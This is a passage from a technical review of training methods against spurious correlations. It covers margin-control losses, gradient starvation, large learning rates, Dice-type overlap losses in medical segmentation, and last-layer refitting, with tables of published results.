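| Spectral decoupling | ℓ(m) + λ·m² | 1.18 | 0.41 | 2.51 |

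- **σ-damp** multiplies the margin by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows. The product peaks at 0.278T, when the margin is 1.278T, and then falls back towards zero. The loss never rises above log 2 ≈ 0.69 for a correct prediction, so the pressure on extremely large margins is weak.
- **σ-stitch** follows cross-entropy up to the threshold u and its mirror image after that. A margin of u + 2 has the same loss as a margin of u − 2.
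- **marg-log** adds a penalty that grows slowly with the size of the score. The threshold is the point at which a further increase in the margin adds as much penalty as it saves in cross-entropy.
- **Spectral decoupling** works in the same way but squares the score, so it penalises large margins much more heavily.

In the linear example, where ERM stayed below 40% on the test data, models trained with the margin-control losses reached perfect or nearly perfect accuracy within 5,000 passes through the data. In a version with 800 dimensions, ERM reached only about 50% with the best ordinary penalty on large weights. Puli and colleagues suggest that a heavy penalty can favour the spurious feature, because that feature's large scale means it needs only a small weight.

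They also trained a network with 200 hidden units on 3,000 examples of 100 dimensions. ERM's accuracy was still below 50% after 40,000 passes, while all four losses reached 100%. The network had about 20,000 weights, so it was overparameterised, but the inputs had far fewer dimensions than there were examples. The network therefore had less noise to use for memorising examples than in the 5,000-dimensional case above.

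### How this differs from giving easy examples less weight

Focal loss still weakly pushes up the margin of a well-classified example, whereas a margin-control loss pushes the margin down once it exceeds a threshold.

The example with weights (1, 0.9) and 95% of the data in the majority shows the difference. The table gives the push on the background's weight at that point, and a positive number means training increases the weight. In the last column, the model has memorised the minority examples using other details, which raises their margins from 0.1 to 1.9.

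| Loss | Push from majority | Push from minority | Total | Total after memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | +0.124 | −0.024 | +0.100 | +0.117 |
| Focal, γ = 2 | +0.006 | −0.013 | −0.007 | +0.006 |
| Spectral decoupling, λ = 0.1 | −0.237 | −0.023 | −0.260 | −0.225 |

Under focal loss, only minority examples push the model to rely less on the background, and this push nearly vanishes once the model memorises them. Under spectral decoupling, about 90% of the push comes from majority examples, so it does not depend on the minority examples remaining hard. However, it stops when every margin reaches 1.18, even if the model equalised the margins by memorising noise.

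### Gradient starvation

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) derived spectral decoupling to remedy gradient starvation, in which a feature learned early leaves the network too little gradient to learn the others.

They illustrate this with two classes of points shaped like interlocking crescents. When the crescents overlapped slightly horizontally, a network learned a curved boundary that followed their shape. After a small shift made the classes separable by a straight line, the network learned an almost straight boundary that passed very close to the points. Longer training, dropout, weight penalties and the Adam optimiser did not restore the curve, but spectral decoupling did.

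Their theory treats a very wide network as a linear function of its parameters and splits its behaviour into separate features, each with its own strength. Feature i starves feature j if strengthening i reduces the trained network's response to j. They prove that starvation occurs under cross-entropy when two features of unequal strength overlap slightly in the training examples.

The remedy comes from following one number per example, α, which is the probability that the network gives to the wrong label and also the size of the loss's slope. With an ordinary penalty on the parameters, α changes at the rate

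dα/dt = η·[log((1 − α)/α) − (1/λ)·α·U·S²·Uᵀ]

where α is now the list of these numbers for all examples, η is the learning rate, S holds the strengths of the features and U records how much of each feature each example contains. The last term links examples that share features, so a strong feature in some examples affects what the network learns from others. If the penalty applies to the network's scores instead, the strengths cancel:

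dα/dt = η·[log((1 − α)/α) − α/λ]

Each example's α now evolves independently and follows the same equation, so all examples settle at the same α and therefore the same margin. Pezeshki and colleagues present the derivation as a way to decouple features, but it also leads to equal margins.

Puli and colleagues object that this theory cannot explain why spectral decoupling works in their linear example. The proof of starvation assumes that each feature belongs mainly to a single input, so any two inputs are nearly orthogonal, with a dot product close to zero. In the linear example, two inputs with the same label and the same spurious feature have a dot product of around 101. Spectral decoupling still gave 100% test accuracy there, and the equal-margin account explains why.

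The objection is sound, but it applies only to the proof of starvation. Pezeshki and colleagues derive the cancellation without assuming that the features barely overlap. The cancellation, however, requires a model that can set the score of every training example independently. A linear model with 300 weights and 1,000 examples cannot do that, so this part of the theory does not cover the linear example either. The cancellation may apply in an overparameterised network, but it does not determine which features the network uses to make the margins equal.

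An experiment on Colored MNIST shows that a network trained with spectral decoupling can still learn the spurious feature. In the test environment, where the colour usually indicates the wrong label, accuracy was 23.7% with ERM and 68.4% with spectral decoupling, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images. When Pezeshki and colleagues removed the digits and left only the colour, both networks scored 9.4%, so both had learned to follow the colour. But the ERM network was completely confident in these predictions and the spectral decoupling network was not, so the shape of the digit could outweigh the colour in the spectral decoupling network when both were present. Invariant risk minimisation, which used the two training environments separately, produced a network that ignored the colour.

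All the methods in this comparison used the test environment to choose their settings. The web version of *Gradient Starvation* calls this "cheating" and says the results should be used only to probe what the networks learned.

### Results on photographs and comments

Puli and colleagues compared the four losses with ERM, JTT and Correct-n-Contrast (CNC). CNC uses a first model to guess the groups, then trains a second model to represent examples with the same label similarly across groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy (%), averaged over two training runs. For the columns marked "groups", they chose settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data. For those marked "labels", they had no group labels and chose settings by accuracy averaged over the classes.

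| Method | Waterbirds, groups | Waterbirds, labels | CelebA, groups | CelebA, labels | CivilComments, groups | CivilComments, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8 | 69.1 | 72.8 | 57.5 | 60.1 | 60.7 |
| JTT | 71.7 | 71.7 | 75.2 | 53.3 | 69.9 | 53.4 |
| CNC | 68.0 | 60.0 | 81.1 | 67.8 | 68.8 | 61.4 |
| σ-damp | 78.6 | 74.8 | 79.4 | 70.8 | 69.6 | 65.6 |
| σ-stitch | 75.9 | 74.5 | 81.1 | 76.7 | 67.8 | 66.0 |
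| marg-log | 78.2 | 77.9 | 82.8 | 74.2 | 68.4 | 66.8 |
| Spectral decoupling | 80.5 | 78.7 | 81.4 | 70.3 | 69.9 | 67.8 |

All four losses beat ERM in every column. With only two runs, small differences are unreliable, and ERM's standard deviation on CelebA was 9.4 points when group labels were available. The gains on CelebA are clearer without group labels, where the four losses beat ERM by 13 to 19 points.

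Lacking group labels also hurt JTT and CNC much more than it hurt the margin-control losses on most datasets. If the core feature determines the label, a model that ignores the spurious feature should have the best ordinary validation accuracy, so finding it depends less on group labels. The margin-control losses add no training time, whereas JTT took two to six times as long per epoch as ERM.

However, the comparison on Waterbirds is unfair to JTT, because Puli and colleagues stopped training its first network after 10, 20 or 30 epochs. JTT's developers found that 40 to 60 epochs worked well, and they reported 86.7%. The margin-control losses reached 76% to 81%, well below the figures of about 90% reported for several methods based on a first model's predictions.

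The gains may also come partly from balancing the classes. In each of the three datasets, more than 75% of examples have the same label, and forcing equal margins across all examples could lead a model to predict that label every time. Puli and colleagues therefore used versions of the losses with different settings for each class, which keep margins similar within a class but not between classes. For spectral decoupling, the penalty becomes λ·(f(x) − γ)², with a separate target score γ for each class. The comparison doesn't include ERM with a similar adjustment, although balancing the classes alone can substantially improve worst-group accuracy.

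Pezeshki and colleagues had earlier used the same kind of adjustment on CelebA, with four settings to tune. Worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% with ERM to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. Their ERM baseline is more than 30 points below the 72.8% that Puli and colleagues obtained by tuning ERM's learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

CelebA also tests the losses when the core feature does not fully predict the recorded label. Puli and colleagues trained a model with σ-damp on a version of the data with groups of equal size, and its worst-group accuracy was only 89%. Many of the images it misclassified had the wrong label, including blond people labelled "not blond". The gains on CelebA therefore show that the losses can help even when some labels are wrong, a case the theory does not cover.

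### Large learning rates

Puli and colleagues tried eight combinations of learning rate (the size of the optimiser's steps) and weight decay for ERM on CelebA, and only two gave a worst-group accuracy above 60%. Every margin-control loss exceeded 70% with all eight combinations, though the researchers used group labels to tune the losses' other settings for each one.

They suggest that large learning rates and strong weight decay make training unstable, which stops the margins from growing and so acts like margin control. Their best ERM model had a loss of about 0.4 on both majority and minority examples, equivalent to a margin of only about 0.7. A run with a smaller learning rate had a higher loss on minority examples than on majority examples, and its worst-group accuracy was about 20 points lower than the best model's. The two runs also differed in weight decay, so comparing them cannot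 isolate the effect of the learning rate.

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, studied the learning rate much more systematically. They tested a range of rates on artificial and natural datasets with several kinds of network, mostly with at least three runs per setting. In most experiments they kept the rate constant, used no weight penalty and trained until the network classified every training example correctly. Higher rates generally improved accuracy on test data in which the spurious feature no longer predicted the label, up to the point where training became unstable. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy (%) across learning rates.

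| Dataset | Spurious feature | Network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | colour of the digit | fully connected | 72.7 | 76.1 |
| Colored MNIST | colour of the digit | ResNet-18 | 68.3 | 91.5 |
| Colored MNIST | colour of the digit | ResNet-50 | 55.7 | 86.4 |
| Double MNIST | a second, brighter digit | ResNet-50 | 42.0 | 95.7 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | a digit joined to a photograph | ResNet-18 | 26.2 | 47.5 |

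The effect was small for the fully connected network and large for the ResNets. In a separate comparison using ResNet-18, tuning the learning rate gave accuracies of up to 92.2% on Colored MNIST and 47.5% on MNIST-CIFAR. Focal loss reached 91.8% and 40.4%, with γ as high as 25. Tuning the batch size, the momentum or a penalty on the weights gave accuracies within about three points of those from tuning the learning rate on both datasets, so most of the benefit was available without a large learning rate.

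On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose only from 40.9% to 48.2%. Barsbey and colleagues describe hair colour as the spurious feature and gender as the core one, the reverse of the usual task, so these figures may not be comparable with those of Puli and colleagues.

Their explanation is that a large learning rate makes a network's weights and scores grow quickly, so its early mistakes on minority examples become more confident. If the scores grow by a factor of k, the loss on a misclassified example grows in proportion to k, while the loss on a correctly classified one shrinks like e^(−αk) for some positive α. The ratio of minority to majority loss therefore grows like k·e^(αk).

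If 95 majority examples have a margin of 1 and 5 minority examples have a margin of −1, the minority accounts for 18% of the loss and 13% of its slope. Multiplying every score by five raises these shares to 98% and 89%. A large learning rate that increases the scores in this way reweights the data in favour of the minority, much as Learning from Failure does, but without a second network. Barsbey and colleagues argue that the resulting large updates repeatedly disrupt the parts of the network that rely on the spurious feature. With a small learning rate, the network can keep those parts and memorise the minority.

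As evidence, they report that test accuracy correlates very strongly with the peak share of the loss that came from minority examples during training. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) describes a related pattern in small transformers, the type of network behind language models. In a model with one layer and one attention head, the ratio of gradients against the shortcut to gradients for it at the end of training was about 1.0 with an imbalance setting of 0.5 and about 2.4 with a setting of 0.7. Both findings are correlations, and neither study altered the gradients directly to test the mechanism.

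The two explanations for high learning rates make different predictions about margins. If high learning rates work by keeping margins equal, the majority and the minority should end up with similar losses. Barsbey and colleagues measured the average majority loss divided by the average minority loss, which would be 1 if all margins were equal. On Colored MNIST, this ratio was 0.0039 with a low learning rate and 0.0034 with a high one, and on Double MNIST it was 0.0095 and 0.0000074, respectively. The networks trained with high learning rates were more robust but further from equal margins, especially on Double MNIST.

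The timing of the learning rate's effect also supports the explanation based on confident mistakes. On Colored MNIST, a high initial learning rate still helped when Barsbey and colleagues cut it to a tenth of its value after 1,000 steps. If the high rate helped by keeping margins small, much of the benefit should have disappeared once the rate fell and the margins could grow.

Puli and colleagues' explanation may still hold for their own experiment. They used a pretrained network, weight decay and early stopping, which all help to keep margins small. Barsbey and colleagues mostly used none of these and trained until the network fitted all the data.

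## Do losses that optimise overlap, such as Dice, help?

Cross-entropy, focal loss and the margin-control losses compute a loss for each example and average the results. An overlap loss scores a whole set of predictions together, by how much the predicted positives overlap with the actual ones. Overlap losses are mainly used for segmentation, where a network labels each pixel of an image, for instance as tumour or healthy tissue. Each pixel is an example, and the positives are the pixels that belong to the object, in this case the tumour.

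### The Dice, Jaccard and Tversky losses

Let TP be the number of positives the model finds, FN the number it misses, and FP the number of negatives it wrongly marks as positive. The usual overlap scores are

Dice = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Jaccard = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Tversky = TP / (TP + α·FP + β·FN)

Each loss is 1 minus the corresponding score. The Dice score is also known as F1, and the Jaccard score as intersection over union (IoU). The Tversky score equals Dice when α and β are both 0.5 and Jaccard when both are 1. A larger β penalises missed positives more heavily.

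Suppose an object covers 100 pixels, and a model marks 80 of them along with 40 pixels of background. Dice is 160/220 = 0.73 and Jaccard is 80/140 = 0.57. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.7, Tversky is 80/106 = 0.75. None of the formulas counts correctly labelled background pixels, so the scores are the same whether the rest of the image has a thousand pixels or a million.

These counts change in jumps, which gives an optimiser no slope to follow, so the training version uses probabilities instead. If pᵢ is the predicted probability that example i is positive, and yᵢ is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative, then

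Dice loss = 1 − 2I/U, where I = Σ pᵢyᵢ and U = Σ (pᵢ + yᵢ)

### The gradient of the Dice loss

Kervadec and de Bruijne (2023), in *On the dice loss gradient and the ways to mimic it*, worked out what this loss does during training. A small increase in pᵢ raises U by the same amount, and raises I by that amount if the example is positive and not at all if it is negative. The quotient rule then gives

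∂(loss)/∂pᵢ = −2(yᵢU − I)/U²

which equals −2(U − I)/U² for every positive and 2I/U² for every negative. I and U are sums over the whole set, so the gradient for one example depends on the predictions for all the others. But it takes only two values within a set. A positive that the model has already found gets exactly the same gradient as one it has missed.

Kervadec and de Bruijne point out that, oddly, the Dice loss gradient on background pixels is zero when the prediction misses the object completely but nonzero when the segmentation is perfect.

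They then replaced the Dice gradient with two constants, −1.9 for object pixels and 0.1 for all others. On heart scans, networks trained with the Adam optimiser had an average Dice score of 82.2% with the Dice loss, 83.0% with the constants and 83.7% with cross-entropy. On prostate scans, the scores were 83.8%, 83.4% and 87.1%. The test sets had only 20 and 10 patients, so these differences are not reliable, but the constants worked about as well as the real Dice gradient. The Dice loss therefore seems to act much like a fixed weighting of object pixels against all others.

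### A rare class among easy negatives

The same formula shows why this weighting suits rare classes. Suppose an example has probability q of being positive, given everything the model can use. In a large set, its average gradient is −2(qU − I)/U², so training raises the prediction whenever q > I/U, which is half the current Dice score. At a Dice score of 0.6, the model should mark any pixel more than 30% likely to belong to the object. A classifier trained with cross-entropy usually marks a pixel only if this probability is above 50%, and few pixels in a faint, thin object may reach that level.

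Korcynski (2026), in *A Boundary-Metric Evaluation Protocol for Whiteboard Stroke Segmentation Under Extreme Imbalance*, tested overlap losses on photographs of whiteboards. Pen strokes cover 1.79% of the average image, so a network that labels everything as background is right on more than 98% of pixels. Korcynski trained the same network three times with each of five losses, including the Tversky loss with α = 0.3 and β = 0.7.

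| Loss | F1, all 12 test images | F1, five images with thin strokes | F1, worst image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.438 | 0.378 | 0.230 |
| Focal | 0.430 | 0.367 | 0.223 |
| Dice | 0.650 | 0.618 | 0.542 |
| Dice + focal | 0.657 | 0.618 | 0.528 |
| Tversky | 0.663 | 0.628 | 0.565 |

The overlap losses raised F1 by more than 20 points, and the differences among them were not statistically significant. Focal loss did not help, even though its inventors designed it for data with many easy negatives. Korcynski attributes this to the network already being confident about most of the background.

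The study used only 34 original photographs, one network and one type of whiteboard. It also applied the same cut-off to all predictions, so a lower cut-off for cross-entropy might have narrowed the gap. Even so, the large gap is good evidence that overlap losses help with rare classes. The photographs had no known spurious feature, so the study does not test robustness to spurious features.

*Dice Loss for Data-imbalanced NLP Tasks* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2019) applied Dice loss to text. A model that finds the answer to a question in a passage has to pick out the words where the answer starts and ends, and all other words are negatives. The question-answering dataset Quoref has 169 negatives for every positive. Dice loss raised BERT's F1 on Quoref from 65.0% to 66.9%. A variant that also gives less weight to confident examples, as focal loss does, reached 67.5%.

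However, the gains did not always grow with class imbalance. When Li and colleagues varied the class balance of a paraphrase dataset, the plain Dice loss added 0.6 points of F1 with 50% positives but only 0.1 with 21%. On sentiment classification, it lowered accuracy from 94.9% to 94.4% with two classes and from 55.6% to 54.6% with five. Li and colleagues advise against using it for tasks judged by accuracy. Waterbirds and CelebA are also judged by accuracy, although their classes are less balanced.

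### Why overlap losses might reduce reliance on the background

A model can only reach a high overlap score by finding the whole object, which should make it learn what the object looks like. The score also doesn't count correctly labelled background, so the model should gain little from learning about the surroundings. By this argument, overlap losses should reduce reliance on spurious features as well as helping with rare classes.

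There is good evidence that learning to locate an object helps, but it comes from changing the labels, not the loss. In *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity*, Saab, Hooper and colleagues (2022) trained networks to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, where the spurious feature was the chest tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. When the tube was no longer a reliable cue, networks trained on one label per image had an AUROC (the probability that a model scores a random positive above a random negative) of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Training with a box around the collapsed region raised it to 0.72, and training with a label for every pixel raised it to 0.82.

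The tube predicts that an X-ray contains a collapsed lung, but is much less useful for predicting which pixels show it. Pixel labels therefore weaken the correlation itself, provided that the tube and the collapsed region overlap little in the image. Hooper, Chen and colleagues make the same argument in *A case for reframing automated medical image classification as segmentation* and report gains of up to 44.8% in this kind of AUROC. They trained their segmentation networks with cross-entropy, so these gains did not depend on an overlap loss.

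Directing a classifier towards the object does not always help, either. In *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025), a Waterbirds classifier's worst-group accuracy rose from 70.5% to 78.1% when it received only the foreground parts of each image. But *The Importance of Background Information for Out of Distribution Generalization* (2022) found that training medical classifiers to focus only on abnormal regions did not improve on ERM.

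### Overlap scores ignore groups

To see what happens when only the loss changes, suppose there are 100 positives and 100 negatives, and the background points to the wrong label for 5 examples in each class. A classifier that uses only the background gets exactly those 10 examples wrong. Another classifier also makes 5 errors in each class, but spreads them evenly over the groups.

| | Background only | Errors spread evenly |
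|---|---|---|
| Positives found | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Negatives marked as positive | 5 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Dice | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Jaccard | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | about 95% |

(An error rate of 5% in a group of five is a quarter of an example, so the 95% is an average over many such datasets.)

All three overlap scores depend only on TP, FP and FN. These counts are the same for both classifiers, so the scores are too, for any α and β in the Tversky score.

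The Waterbirds training set gives a similar result. A model that labels every bird "landbird" has an accuracy of 77% but a Dice score of 0 for waterbirds, so Dice strongly discourages ignoring the rarer class. A model that uses only the background correctly labels 1,057 of the 1,113 waterbirds and mislabels 184 landbirds as waterbirds, for a Dice score of 0.90. Dice corrects for imbalance between classes but not between groups within a class.

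The Dice loss might even weaken the influence of minority examples during training. Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability p of 0.9 on the 95 majority positives and 0.1 on the 5 minority positives. Under cross-entropy, the slope with respect to the model's score is 0.1 for each majority example and 0.9 for each minority example, so the minority provides 32% of the total. Under the Dice loss, the slope is the same constant times p(1 − p) for every example, and p(1 − p) is 0.09 for both groups, so the minority provides only 5% of the total, equal to its share of the examples.

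Generalised cross-entropy with q = 1 behaves the same way, apart from the class weighting. Nam and colleagues used that loss with q = 0.7 to make a network rely more on the spurious feature, so the Dice loss on its own could plausibly increase reliance on the background.

The effect is weaker in segmentation if each image has its own Dice score. If a bird covers n pixels and the network assigns all of them to the wrong class, the gradient on each pixel for the true class is −2/n. For a perfectly segmented bird, it is −1/(2n), a quarter of the size. The misclassified image has more influence than the perfectly segmented one, although still less than under cross-entropy in this example.

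### The right outline with the wrong label

Pixel labels are also less useful when a network must classify the object it finds. In Waterbirds, the background doesn't help identify which pixels belong to the bird, but it predicts the type of bird equally well whether the network labels each pixel or the whole image.

Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026) tested this case directly in *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*. They turned Waterbirds into a segmentation dataset, Waterbirds-Seg, in which the network labels each pixel as landbird, waterbird or background. The training set had 1,167 images in each majority group and 62 in each minority group, a correlation of 95%. A comparison set of about the same size had 615 images in each group. They built a second dataset from COCO photographs of cats and dogs, with most cats indoors and most dogs outdoors. Both test sets had equal numbers of images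 from all four groups.

The networks were U-Nets, a standard design for segmentation, built on either ResNet-50 or a transformer called MiT-B2. Achara and colleagues divided the pixels of each true object into those given the right type, those given the wrong type (such as a cat pixel labelled "dog") and those missed (labelled as background). The table gives the percentages at a correlation of 95%.

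| Dataset | Network | Loss | Right type | Wrong type | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-Seg | ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy | 83.4 | 12.6 | 4.0 |
| Waterbirds-Seg | ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy + Dice | 85.0 | 11.7 | 3.3 |
| Waterbirds-Seg | MiT-B2 | Cross-entropy | 87.1 | 10.0 | 2.9 |
| Waterbirds-Seg | MiT-B2 | Cross-entropy + Dice | 86.8 | 10.0 | 3.1 |
| Cats and dogs | ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy | 77.4 | 11.6 | 10.9 |
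| Cats and dogs | ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy + Dice | 76.7 | 10.1 | 13.2 |
| Cats and dogs | MiT-B2 | Cross-entropy | 88.3 | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| Cats and dogs | MiT-B2 | Cross-entropy + Dice | 86.9 | 4.5 | 8.6 |

With ResNet-50, adding Dice reduced the share of pixels with the wrong type by about one percentage point. With MiT-B2, it made no difference to this share on birds and increased it on cats and dogs. The reduction for ResNet-50 on cats and dogs came with a larger rise in missed pixels, so fewer pixels had the right type overall. The tables don't include variation between runs, and differences this small may be due to chance.

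Balancing the training data had a much larger effect. On Waterbirds-Seg with equal groups and cross-entropy alone, the share of pixels with the wrong type was 5.7% for ResNet-50 and 6.1% for MiT-B2. Adding Dice reduced these to 5.3% and 3.6%. Dice therefore helped MiT-B2 tell the birds apart when the background was uninformative, but this benefit disappeared when the background predicted the label. Group DRO used the group labels but still gave 11.7% and 11.5% at the 95% correlation.

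When the networks made errors, they often still outlined the object correctly. Some labelled an indoor dog as a cat, and others split a single bird into a landbird part and a waterbird part. Overlap differed between the majority and minority groups for every loss. Achara and colleagues conclude that a network with good overlap may still misidentify the object when the background changes.

They also hid parts of the test images. Compared with networks trained on balanced data, those trained on the correlated data had the largest increase in wrong types when they covered the bird with a uniform colour, leaving only the background. Covering the background instead caused a smaller increase, which was clearest on Waterbirds-Seg. The correlation had therefore also impaired recognition of the bird itself, so removing the background at test time would not fully correct the network's errors.

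These experiments always combined Dice with cross-entropy, as is common practice, so they do not show what Dice does alone. However, they are evidence against the claim that Dice protects a network from a misleading background.

### Images that contain no object

Overlap losses can make a network less reliable when test images contain no object. Galdran, Carneiro and González Ballester (2022), in *On the Optimal Combination of Cross-Entropy and Soft Dice Losses*, trained networks to outline polyps in endoscopy images and ulcers in photographs of feet. Every training image contained a lesion, but some test images did not. A network scored 1 on a lesion-free image if it marked nothing and 0 otherwise. The table gives average Dice scores (%) for networks based on ResNet-50.

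| Training loss | Polyps, all with lesions | Polyps, some lesion-free | Ulcers, all with lesions | Ulcers, some lesion-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90.4 | 88.4 | 76.4 | 68.0 |
| Dice | 88.8 | 81.2 | 76.9 | 65.2 |
| Cross-entropy + Dice | 90.7 | 85.2 | 78.1 | 65.0 |
| Cross-entropy, then Dice for the last 10% of training | 90.1 | 89.7 | 77.0 | 68.3 |

The columns use different images, so only comparisons within a column are fair. The sum of the two losses did best when every image had a lesion, but did worse than cross-entropy when lesion-free images were included. Across the eight networks tested, using only the Dice loss was nearly always the worst choice on the mixed test sets.

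About 9% of the polyp test images contained no lesions. The cross-entropy network marked nothing in 7% of the images and the Dice network in only 1%. This difference could explain most of the 7-point gap between their scores.

This may be because an empty prediction always has a Dice score of 0 when every training image contains a lesion, so marking the most likely spot can never score lower. Adding lesion-free images alone would not fix this, because on those images I is 0 and the basic Dice score is 0 for any prediction, so the loss has no gradient. *Generalizable automated ischaemic stroke lesion segmentation with vision transformers* (2025) therefore adds a separate penalty for false positives on brain scans without lesions.

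In this failure, the change is in how often an object is present, whereas in Waterbirds a feature of the images points to the wrong label. It still matters when choosing a loss, because the combination that scores best on ordinary validation data can be a poor choice in a clinic that also examines healthy patients.

### Shortcuts in medical segmentation

Segmentation networks can also learn ordinary spurious features. Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, found an example in skin-lesion photographs, where the lesion usually lies near the centre. Convolutional networks commonly add zeros around the edge of an image so that the output is the same size as the input. These zeros let the network detect that a pixel is near the border, where pixels in the training data are almost always healthy skin.

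Lin, Weng and colleagues trained a U-Net with the Dice loss on these photographs. The network learned to label the border as background, and its performance fell with distance from the centre. So a network can benefit from background cues even under an overlap loss. Dice does not reward correct background pixels, but it penalises false positives, and a cue that reliably indicates background helps the network avoid them.

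Cropping the training images so that lesions could appear anywhere stopped performance from depending on the distance from the centre. *Optimization in Sparse 2D to Dense 3D Weakly Supervised Learning* (2026) similarly applies strong geometric changes to spinal cord training scans to stop the network from relying on position.

Lin, Weng and colleagues give a second example from fetal ultrasound, where clinicians add text and measurement marks to the saved images. A network trained on about 3,000 of these images learned to use the marks. Removing them from the test images lowered the average Dice score by 2 points for the femur and 6 points for the head. In videos of a frozen scan, the network's outline changed as the sonographer added marks, even though the anatomy did not. The overlap between its outlines of the head before and after the marks were added averaged 89.1%. Training on images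 without the marks raised this to 98.4%.

### Overlap between two predictions

An overlap loss can also compare a network's predictions with each other. Torpmann-Hagen, Thambawita and colleagues (2022), in *Segmentation Consistency Training*, give a network each image twice, once in its original form and once with changes such as rotation, noise, distortion or altered colours. Their segmentation inconsistency loss penalises changes in the prediction that the changes to the image do not justify:

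inconsistency = (pixels whose prediction changes when it should not, or fails to change when it should) / (pixels marked in any of the two predictions and two true masks)

If the change does not alter the true mask, as with added noise, the numerator is the number of pixels on which the two predictions differ. Replacing set operations with arithmetic on probabilities makes the loss differentiable. For example, the intersection of A and B becomes AB, and their union becomes A + B − AB.

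A network that marks every pixel in every image is perfectly consistent under added noise, so this loss cannot be used alone. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues combine it with the Jaccard loss:

loss = (1 − IoU) · Jaccard loss + IoU · inconsistency

Early in training, when IoU is low, the network mainly learns to find the object. Consistency counts for more as its segmentations improve.

They trained four kinds of network on one polyp dataset, with ten runs each, and tested them on three datasets from other sources. The table shows the published IoU scores (%), averaged over the four networks.

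| Test dataset | No image changes | Ordinary augmentation | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kvasir-SEG (same source as training) | 82.2 | 84.9 | 85.0 |
| Etis-LaribDB | 38.3 | 44.2 | 47.4 |
| CVC-ClinicDB | 66.5 | 71.2 | 72.3 |
| EndoCV2020 | 59.6 | 66.6 | 67.7 |

Ordinary augmentation, which trains on changed images without comparing predictions, accounted for most of the improvement. Consistency training added 1 to 3 points on the new sources and almost nothing on the original one. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues acknowledge that part of this gain may come from effectively larger batches, since the method processes two versions of every image.

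The method can discourage reliance on a spurious feature only if the image changes affect that feature. A network that identifies birds by their background could give the same answer before and after added noise or a rotation, and its inconsistency would be zero. Achara and colleagues ran a more direct test by altering background regions during ordinary cross-entropy training. On Waterbirds-Seg, this reduced the share of pixels with the wrong type from 12.6% to 11.7% for ResNet-50 and left it at 10.0% for MiT-B2. Adding Dice gave the same results.

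## Does restricting the classifier to a linear layer help?

A neural network's last layer is a linear classifier that turns the features from the earlier layers into scores. Researchers can keep those features fixed and train only the last layer, instead of changing the loss for the whole network. This can work if the network has learned the core feature but gives it too little weight, though not if the features contain no usable information about it.

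### Refitting the last layer on balanced data

Kirichenko and colleagues introduced Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which starts with a network trained by ERM on the ordinary, biased data. DFR replaces the last layer with one fitted to a small held-out set that has the same number of examples from every group. The new layer is fitted with logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy. They repeated the fit on ten random balanced samples and averaged the weights. They also used a penalty that sets many weights to zero, because the balanced set was small compared with the number of features.

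| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, DFR | Average, ERM | Average, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

Worst-group accuracy rose by 9 to 41 points, while average accuracy fell by up to 5. Group DRO needs group labels for the whole training set, but DFR roughly matched it on every dataset except MultiNLI, where DFR was 3 points lower.

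*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) then used DFR to test whether group DRO learns better features than ERM. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for group DRO. Refitting both last layers on balanced data changed these figures to 91.1% and 90.0%. Across six datasets, none of the special training methods beat ERM by more than one or two points after refitting. Most of group DRO's advantage therefore came from a better last layer.

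The same seems to be true of weight decay. On CelebA, networks trained without it had the lowest worst-group accuracy before refitting, about 5 points behind the best setting, but the highest afterwards.

Good results on Waterbirds may owe more to pretraining than to what the network learns from the Waterbirds images. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fitted only its last layer to balanced Waterbirds data. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when they first trained the whole network on the biased Waterbirds images. For a larger network, pretrained on a version of ImageNet that includes many of the same bird species, the figures were 94.0% and 94.3%. They advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning. On the other image datasets, training on the target data improved the features of every network they tried.

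DFR fails if training has suppressed the core feature too strongly. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with joined images like those of Shah and colleagues. One half of each image showed a handwritten digit, which was the spurious feature, and the other half held the core feature. When the digit always matched the label in training, the networks again relied on it completely. A linear classifier could still recover the core feature accurately if the other half showed another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it showed a photograph of a car or truck. If 1% or 5% of the training examples broke the correlation, the classifier could recover the core feature in all three cases.

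Refitting the last layer also changes some biases less than retraining the whole network does. When an image has the shape of one object and the texture of another, an ordinary ImageNet network classifies it by shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

### Fine-tuning and linear probing

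Fine-tuning updates every layer of a pretrained network, while linear probing trains only a new last layer. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains why linear probing can do better on unfamiliar data.

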